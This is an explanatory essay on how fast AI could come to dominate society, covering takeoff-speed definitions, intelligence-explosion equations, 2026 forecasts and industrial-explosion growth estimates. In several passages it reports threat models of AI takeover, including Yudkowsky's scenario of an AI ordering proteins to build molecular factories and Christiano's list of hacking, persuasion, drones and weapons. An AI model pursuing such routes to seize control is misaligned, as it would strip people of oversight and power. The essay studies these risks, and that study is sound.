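# Could a machine-dominated society emerge faster than human civilisation did, and what would determine its course?

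## What the question means and how long human civilisation took

A machine-dominated society is one in which AI systems, and the machines they direct, do most of the productive work and make most of the important decisions, whoever formally owns them. No such society exists. The argument that one could form quickly goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would start an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Good's argument and asked how long the step from human-level machines to far more capable ones would take, with possible answers ranging from minutes to centuries.

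People took roughly 300,000 years to reach industrial society, and most of the change came in the last 250. To judge whether machines would be faster, we first need to define what change we are measuring and when to start counting for humans.

### Capability, output and control

The definition above combines three quantities. Capability is what AI systems can do, output is the share of production that comes from them, and control is the share of decisions that people can no longer reverse. Control can be much smaller than the share of decisions that software makes. For example, if a bank's program approves every loan, those decisions don't count towards control as long as managers can later overrule the program.

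Each of the three can change without the others. For example, suppose AI systems could do nearly all office and laboratory work, but regulation and safety concerns kept them out of most workplaces for decades. Capability would have increased greatly, while production and decision-making would be much the same as before. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how fast AI could go from significant to overwhelming importance, includes a case like this.

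If a country built ten times as many of its existing types of warehouse robots and automated looms, machines would account for a larger share of its output. The machines would have no new abilities, and their owners and the legislature could still switch them off.

Control is the hardest to imagine shifting to machines on its own. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, imagined a stock-trading program that arranges its investments so that shutting it down would ruin many powerful institutions. Such a program would need no general intelligence and would manufacture nothing, yet people would have lost the power to decide whether to shut it down.

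So a forecast that "AI will take over" by some date can be right on one measure and wrong on the other two. Economic statistics track the second measure and can fail to reflect the third at all.

### The human timetable

The dates below are approximate, and each marks the first known appearance of something somewhere, or the conventional start of a period.

| Step | Date | Years since the previous step | Years before 2026 |
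|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago | – | 300,000 |
| Farming | about 9000 BC | 289,000 | 11,000 |
| First cities and states | about 3400 BC | 5,600 | 5,400 |
| Writing | about 3200 BC | 200 | 5,200 |
| Industrialisation | about 1760 | 4,960 | 266 |
| Electronic computing | 1940s | about 180 | about 80 |

The oldest entry rests on fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. The farming date is the one Daniel Kokotajlo used in a study of economic history for the research group AI Impacts. Foraging takes up about 96% of the span, and the period since 1760 less than a thousandth. Growth was slow while the population was small and sped up as population and technology reinforced each other.

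Dating civilisation by its first appearance makes its development look faster than it was. When the Mesopotamian city-states arose, almost everyone else lived without a state, and people in large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia continued to do so until quite recently.

The gap between farming and the state is the best measured of these intervals. In *Transition to agriculture and first state presence*, Borcan, Olsson and Putterman (2021) dated both steps for the territories of 159 present-day countries. They measured from the time a substantial population somewhere in the territory first lived mainly on crops and domesticated animals to the first political authority above the level of the tribe. The lag averaged 3,406 years in the territories of the eight present-day countries where states arose with no earlier model nearby (Iraq, Iran, Egypt, India, Pakistan, China, Mexico and Peru).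 It averaged about 3,100 years across all states that developed from within, and 2,731 years where outsiders imposed the first state by conquest or colonisation.

The table's figure of 5,600 years is longer than Borcan and colleagues' figure for two reasons. The table starts from the beginnings of farming, whereas Borcan and colleagues start from the point at which people depended on it, which was much later. The table also follows the region that farmed first, and states generally took longest to form where farming began early. They took about 5,000 years to form on the territory of modern Turkey and about 600 in Angola.

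That shrinking lag bears on machines because one explanation for it is that late starters could learn from existing states. Borcan and colleagues find their results consistent with this, but the support is weaker than it first looks. In territories that had examples to learn from, each extra millennium of farming goes with a state that is about 430 years older, or 317 years after controlling for geography and region. Among the eight territories without examples, the figure is nearly the same, at 414 years, although with so few cases it depends heavily on Mexico and Peru. Also, every territory in the data had a state by the year 2000, so one that took up farming late could not have shown a long lag, with or without examples to copy. That leaves the simple averages, which show that an imposed state came only about a fifth sooner than an unaided one.

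### A low bar or a high one

If we count from the first humans, a machine-dominated society could take five thousand years to form and still easily emerge faster than human civilisation did. No serious forecast is anywhere near that long. Counting from the first factories, in 1760, is a much stricter test. In the 266 years since then, industry has changed how most people work and how states govern them. A machine-dominated society would have to cause change on that scale in less time.

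Even this stricter comparison leaves plenty of time. If we count from the computers of the 1940s, about 80 of the 266 years have passed, so a change spread over the next several decades would still be faster. The disagreement is therefore about how much faster, which matters because a society with forty years to adapt is in a very different position from one with four months.

The two timelines also start from different points. The first farmers had no roads, no metal tools and no experienced farmers to learn from. AI systems start with everything people have already built and written, including power stations, chip factories, legal codes and scientific literature. Humans spent nearly all of their 300,000 years producing that inheritance, so comparing the two totals directly is somewhat misleading.

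Bostrom thought the inheritance might also produce a sudden jump. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises his argument, a machine that reached human level could quickly read the whole internet and become much more able as a result. A commenter in the same discussion asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Current practice supports the objection, because developers train language models on enormous quantities of human text from the outset, so the gain from reading it comes early and only once. The inheritance gives machines a high starting point, but any rapid progress from there must have another source.

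### What counts as a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its economic effects accelerate to match. *Takeoff*, from the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes the speed of this process from timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives. Someone can expect a late arrival and a fast takeoff without contradiction.

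Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the calendar. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the categories is a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff is fast if the effort rises sharply while the system gets no harder to improve, perhaps because the system starts to improve itself.

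In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) wanted a test that economic data could settle, so he used doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year. At that rate it doubles after *n* years, where 1.03ⁿ = 2, so *n* = ln 2 / ln 1.03, or about 23 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%.

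Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling, and so on. He expects this pattern because somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody builds the very powerful one, and the worse version will already have large effects.

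"Slow" is misleading here, because it describes a world economy growing six times as fast as today's, only a few years before it reaches a growth rate that the world economy as a whole has never seen. By Bostrom's definitions, a change over that span would be moderate, so the two men could agree on every date and still use different labels.

Kokotajlo applied Christiano's test to estimates of past world output, looking for any doubling in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Estimates for these periods are sparse, and he treats the older case as less certain. By this test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, because output had already been doubling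 faster and faster before it.

Davidson turned the test into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the one that followed it. He calls a takeoff fast if the ratio reaches 4 and slow if it stays at 2 or below. The ratio was between 2 and 3 for the four doublings from 1100 to 1913, and has been under 2 for all five since. His best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, which is at or just below his threshold for fast. He put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

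### Speed of capabilities, speed of impacts

Bostrom's scheme measures what machines can do, while Christiano's measures what happens to the economy. Davidson calls the first capabilities takeoff and the second impact takeoff, and proposes a way to measure each.

He measures how fast capabilities advance by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The summary published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy opens with the same definition. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, so he deliberately leaves out most of the delay in real workplaces. He measures how fast impacts grow by the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%.

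A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely but does not guarantee it. In the growth model behind Davidson's report, adding unlimited cognitive labour to a fixed stock of buildings, machines and technology raises output only about fourfold, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. On the other hand, impacts will arrive faster than the capabilities did if organisations adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system with goals of its own takes power by force, which nobody could have predicted from output statistics.

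Even perfectly steady progress can look abrupt in economic figures. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about Christiano's test, and a reply to the post gives the arithmetic. Suppose AI output adds to human output, which stays fixed at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
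| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output doubles in the fifth year. It very nearly doubles over the preceding four, and a little ordinary human growth makes up the difference, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow. It would not qualify if AI output quadrupled each year. Yet the growth figures would have looked fairly ordinary until three years before the end. The respondent, apparently Christiano, had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with almost all of it in worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast. He also expected people and AI to produce more together than separately, which would spread the growth over more years.

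### Terms for the mechanisms

People who disagree about speed mostly disagree about mechanism. Those who expect a takeoff within months or a few years usually have in mind an intelligence explosion in which AI accelerates AI progress, compressing years of advances into months or less. This is a somewhat narrower sense of the term than Good's. AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on computers or in the world, would do much of the work. Whether the process is self-reinforcing depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, defined as the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research accelerates.

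The physical counterpart is an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, and production accelerates. This might be a new growth mode, a long period in which world output doubles at a roughly steady rate, as it did under foraging and then under farming.

Forecasts that the change will take decades are based on diffusion and weak links. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention to ordinary use across firms, households and governments. Weak links are tasks that nobody can yet automate, which limit total output however productive the automated tasks become.

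Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without any single seizure of power. Lock-in means that early choices about values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. It could follow a takeoff of any speed.

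## The view that months or a few years would be enough

The shortest forecasts depend on AI automating AI research before most other jobs. This is plausible because AI research happens almost entirely on computers, its results are often easy to measure, and a company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Improved systems could then start immediately on the next improvement. If each round made the automated workforce larger or more capable, the rounds would get shorter.

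### From Good's argument to a rate of return

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) opens by quoting a passage in which Good called the first machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises alone don't guarantee one. Suppose the machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, yet their capability levels off about 21% above that of the first.

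Good did not say how large the gains would be. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment, the extra thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

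The reactor's neutron level grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006 each round, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay between rounds therefore matters as much as the return on each round. For AI, better chips are like the late neutrons because a chip factory takes years to build, while better software can go into use almost at once. In Yudkowsky's fast case, an AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new factories.

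He also described two slower cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because most problems require exponentially more computing power for each further gain, and even millions of artificial geniuses add little. In the second, *k* is slightly above 1 and AI gradually raises economic growth, roughly as the economist Robin Hanson predicted, until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double.

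Yudkowsky argued for the fast case from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains don't seem to become exponentially harder to find. People also could never use what they gained from farming or science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. He called this account of evolution "incredibly oversimplified", and he doubted that anyone could calculate *k* for a mind as Fermi had for uranium.

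### Davidson's numbers

Ten years later, Davidson's takeoff report replaced *k* with quantities that people could at least estimate. He used effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, his best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

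The time to cross that gap depends heavily on how much AI helps. Davidson expected human investment alone to deliver an average of a factor of ten every two years, and at that pace a factor of 10,000 takes eight years. A more careful simulation, also without help from AI, gave about 12 years. When he let AI gradually take over research and the wider economy, the same simulation gave about five. He then ran the model across the whole range of uncertain inputs and got a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

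He expected the next step, from AI that matches human professionals to AI far beyond them, to take less than a year. Automated researchers would increase the effort going into software more than tenfold, and algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Davidson widened his own estimate, partly to allow for the workplace delays that the model left out, and gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of more than 20 years.

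### The feedback equation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed current version of this view. Its authors include Davidson, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chan and colleagues start with the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. AI systems have used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a time limit of one working day, so OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers once AI reached expert level. This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. Even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers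 now at the leading companies.

The feedback comes from what those researchers produce. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, which is E^λ / A^β. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder each percentage gain becomes as the software improves.

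As long as people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, *E* depends on *A*. Software that runs twice as efficiently allows twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where *k* is now just a constant. (If the software gets more capable instead of cheaper to run, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion, and they admit that this is questionable.) Substituting for *E* gives

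growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate therefore rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, software improves at a steady exponential rate, and if *r* is below 1, progress gradually slows.

The threshold exists because a workforce that has doubled needs twice as many new researchers as before to grow by another 1%. Unless its output has also at least doubled, growth will slow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain *r* this way and put the chance that software alone meets the threshold at about 50%, if people do nothing to hold it back. They also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as the software approaches physical limits, so even an explosion would level off.

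### A tenfold pace in 17 months

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

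| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

The pace passes ten times its starting level during the ninth doubling, about 17 months after full automation. From then on, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

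The example is conservative in starting at the present pace, with no immediate jump when millions of automated researchers begin work. But it also favours rapid progress by leaving out any shortage of computing power or data and by using a surprisingly high value for λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the obstacles. If λ were 0.8 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

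The arithmetic in the table is a reasonable guide to the first few doublings but a poor one to the last. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so the later gains would have to come from repeatedly improving an existing system or from much faster training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go. The equation also breaks down completely if we continue the series, because infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months.

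Even with much less acceleration, growth would be fast by human standards. An automated workforce that doubled steadily every 4.5 months would grow 100-fold in about two and a half years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But a workforce 100 times as large doesn't make 100 times as many discoveries. Chan and colleagues point out that keeping progress steady in computer hardware, farming and drug development has required more and more researchers.

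### The forecasts of November 2026

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story that puts dates on this mechanism. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors and builds the largest data centres in the world. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. In 2027 the company has AI that can take over its programming and then its research, and by 2030 AI systems have taken control from people.

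Some of the same people later expected a slower course. By August 2026, Kokotajlo put even odds on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, and the forecaster Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. The term means an AI system so capable that a company would rather rely on such systems alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast date forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown. If companies or governments did pause development and no superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027,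 that would not show that the forecast was wrong.

Their main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They inferred from it that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. They then projected several trends forward and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their own full model gave February 2027 after they discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7 figure.

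That last date deserves the least weight. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the model, and Lifland and colleagues could not settle why the model had been wrong. Some of the other methods also rely on figures from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than several independent estimates would be. The forecasts also change a lot: earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project, which publishes them, had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

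### Christiano in 2018 and in 2026

Christiano has also moved closer to the fast view. In 2018 he expected world output to double over four years before it doubled in one. He began the public lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as people do now, and a person who tried to stop them would have as little hope as one person facing the US military.

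If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, Christiano thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not. He expects more care than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally high. He also told his audience that he had no quantitative model and no comparable past cases, so that any number is a subjective opinion. (Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was speaking for himself.)

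His timeline for capabilities is even shorter. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if development does not slow. The notes to an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano – Preventing an AI Takeover*, described his timelines as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

AI's progress in mathematics helped change his mind. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said in the second lecture that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than had been made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. The two fields are similar enough that the question is a serious one. But he acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends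 more on computing power, so the surge in mathematics is only indirect evidence about machine learning.

Christiano's 2018 forecast was about output, while his recent statements are about capability and control, so both can hold for a while. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, output growing at recent rates would not have completed a four-year doubling by then. The 2018 forecast would be wrong if output then doubled within a single year, but a four-year doubling could still come before a one-year doubling if shortages of factories and equipment held production back for several years. He concedes more about the pace of the technology. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated".

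People who take the fast view seriously still disagree about the odds. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that others now treat the date as the default. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who argued the slower side and whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave it about 20%, which is still a lot for an event this large.

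### From superhuman research to control

Even if all of this happened on schedule, a company with extraordinary researchers in its data centres would still be far from a machine-dominated society. People who hold the fast view describe two ways the first could lead to the second.

One route goes through the economy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a faster camp that expects 10 million digital researchers to become 300 million smarter-than-human systems in less than a year. Companies would put these systems to work on chips, robots and science, then on everything else. Because the systems could step into existing jobs, they would spread much faster than earlier technologies did. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific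 and technological development into years or months.

The other way is for machines to gain control first and take over production later. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories selling made-to-order proteins, uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and soon has technology that nobody else can match. Christiano's lectures cover more familiar means of gaining control, including hacking, political persuasion, drones and new weapons. Machines might then hold power while people still did nearly all the physical work.

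There may also be very little time to intervene. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that superintelligence too powerful to control could arrive perhaps a year or less after AI research is automated. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research would gradually lose the expertise to notice problems in it. They also worry that a government or company could use its lead to escape every existing check on its power. That would be a different kind of disaster, because a very small number of people would still make the decisions.

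People who hold this view are least sure about this step from the laboratory to society. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to approve new technology. They also think AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a reason in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*: training data make it easier to improve up to the human level than to go beyond it. He expects systems that beat experts to be far better than them in some ways and hopeless in others, for example by forgetting the problem halfway through.

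In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI had to solve protein structure prediction before it could build anything. AlphaFold, an AI tool specialised for that task, has since done so, earning its creators a Nobel Prize, but molecular factories have not followed. AlphaFold was never meant to build them, so this doesn't refute the scenario, but it does show that solving the intellectual part of a problem can leave most of the physical work undone.

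80,000 Hours thinks the case for acceleration is stronger than most people realise, but says it would stall without robots because more intelligence would eventually stop being useful. For example, everyone might already have the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision, and another AI chip would then earn less than it cost to make.

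## The view that factories, energy and robots would set the pace

On this view, a society in which machines do most of the work would develop only as fast as machines could build more machines. Such a society needs physical production, and even 300 million brilliant AI systems could not dig up copper or pour concrete from inside a data centre. If AI learned to control robots as well as people control their hands, this could cause an industrial explosion.

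In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to start later than the feedback in AI research and to run more slowly. Data on physical tasks are scarcer and more expensive to collect than data on office work. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of robots. Davidson and Hadshar call their post a rough research note, so its figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

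### Three stages

In the first stage, people still do the manual work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can advise each of them in real time, redesign whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: average workers come closer to the best ones (about 2×), average firms come closer to the best-run ones (about 3×), and office workers who have lost their jobs take manual ones (about 2×). The product is 12, which they round down to about ten.

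Tenfold is probably too high. The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average ones, and AI could not copy everything that makes a firm productive. The physicist Damon Binder looked at a similar gap in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow. In the US data he uses, a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between good and bad factories. Ten times the output would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, which better advice cannot supply. Davidson's own takeoff report estimated that unlimited thinking with a fixed stock of equipment would bring about a fourfold gain.

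In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would do the copying, with some factories making parts for the machines that make parts for other machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

One way to estimate the pace is to compare what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to about 48% of their physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less.

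The other way is to calculate how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. But doubling the robot population that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

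The estimate of one doubling a year is less certain than the agreement between the two methods suggests. The post's main text puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with an estimate of a few years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

The third stage is manufacturing by machines on a very small scale, which could double in days or weeks. Small objects are generally quicker to build than large ones, and some living things replicate quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Unlike these animals, however, the machines would have to be able to rebuild everything in a modern economy, directly or through other machines.

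Davidson and Hadshar also projected existing cost trends. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. If robots kept getting cheaper at the rates seen in other industries, by the time there were that many, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the rate. A method that can produce a doubling time of less than a second is not a reliable guide so far from present conditions, and this stage is the most speculative of the three.

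### From one million robots to eight billion

How quickly robots could multiply depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that one million robots can do all the work of making more robots, and that the first doubling takes a year. Thirteen doublings would produce about 8.2 billion robots, or roughly one for each person alive.

| Doubling | Robots | Years, at one doubling a year | Years, if each doubling takes 20% less time | Length of this doubling in the faster case |
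|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 million | 1 | 1.0 | 12 months |
| 3rd | 8 million | 3 | 2.4 | 7.7 months |
| 5th | 32 million | 5 | 3.4 | 4.9 months |
| 8th | 256 million | 8 | 4.2 | 2.5 months |
| 10th | 1 billion | 10 | 4.5 | 1.6 months |
| 13th | 8.2 billion | 13 | 4.7 | 25 days |

Davidson and Hadshar base the 20% figure on estimates they collected of how many times production must double before costs halve. They reason that robots which cost half as much to make would multiply twice as fast. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings, which would make each doubling take about 20% less time than the one before. For robots, they expect costs to halve after between one and five doublings. The 13 doublings would then take about two years if costs halved with every doubling, and about six and a half years if they halved with every five.

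Construction time limits the faster case. Binder works out why with a single equation. Suppose a stock of machines produces new machines worth *a* times its own value each year, but each new machine takes *L* years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

The last factor is the size of the stock *L* years ago compared with now, since only machines that existed then could have made the ones entering use today. If *a* is 1 and the delay is six months, *g* is about 0.70 and the stock doubles in about a year. Machines ten times as productive would raise *g* only to about 2.65, and the stock would double in three months. Without the delay, those machines would double the stock in 25 days. So the last few doublings in the table would need factories that can be built in days or weeks.

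### A growth rate from American industry data

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast the whole economy could grow if AI could do all human work but nobody invented anything else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people can, at a competitive cost. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

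He starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover what about 400 industries buy from one another. For aluminium smelting, the entries include electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables cover the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out. Binder takes out the human workers, puts in the robots and computers that would replace them, and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. For each good, this means

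output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

He then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest while producing enough of every good. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute this maximum growth rate.

Suppose an industry needs $1 of equipment for every $1 of yearly output, and each $1 of output uses up 40 cents of materials and wears out 8 cents of equipment. That leaves 52 cents for new equipment, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.52 a year and doubles in about 16 months.

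The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these results using the real tables and assuming that factories run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
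| New equipment takes a month to come into use and new buildings take six | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates are much higher than today's because an extra factory is now of little use without extra workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces things that have worn out. If factories could also make the workers, it would be worth reinvesting much more.

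Robots themselves are a small part of what limits growth. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy would still take about a year to double. In the mix of output that grows fastest, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4%, while construction and machinery together make up about 37%, up from 6% today. In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, although he concludes from these shares that it would make no significant difference.

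The calculation leaves out improvements as well as obstacles. When Binder assumes firms can drop offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, his central estimate falls to between four and eight months. He considers some of these gains much more certain than others.

Today's economy would also need several years to reach the mix of production that grows fastest, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder models this change in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. If the economy invests half its output and construction takes about half a year, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. The economy would therefore double yearly only after years of rebuilding, counted from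 when AI can do all the work.

That condition is the main reason for caution. In a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He says that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

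### Growth from ordinary jobs

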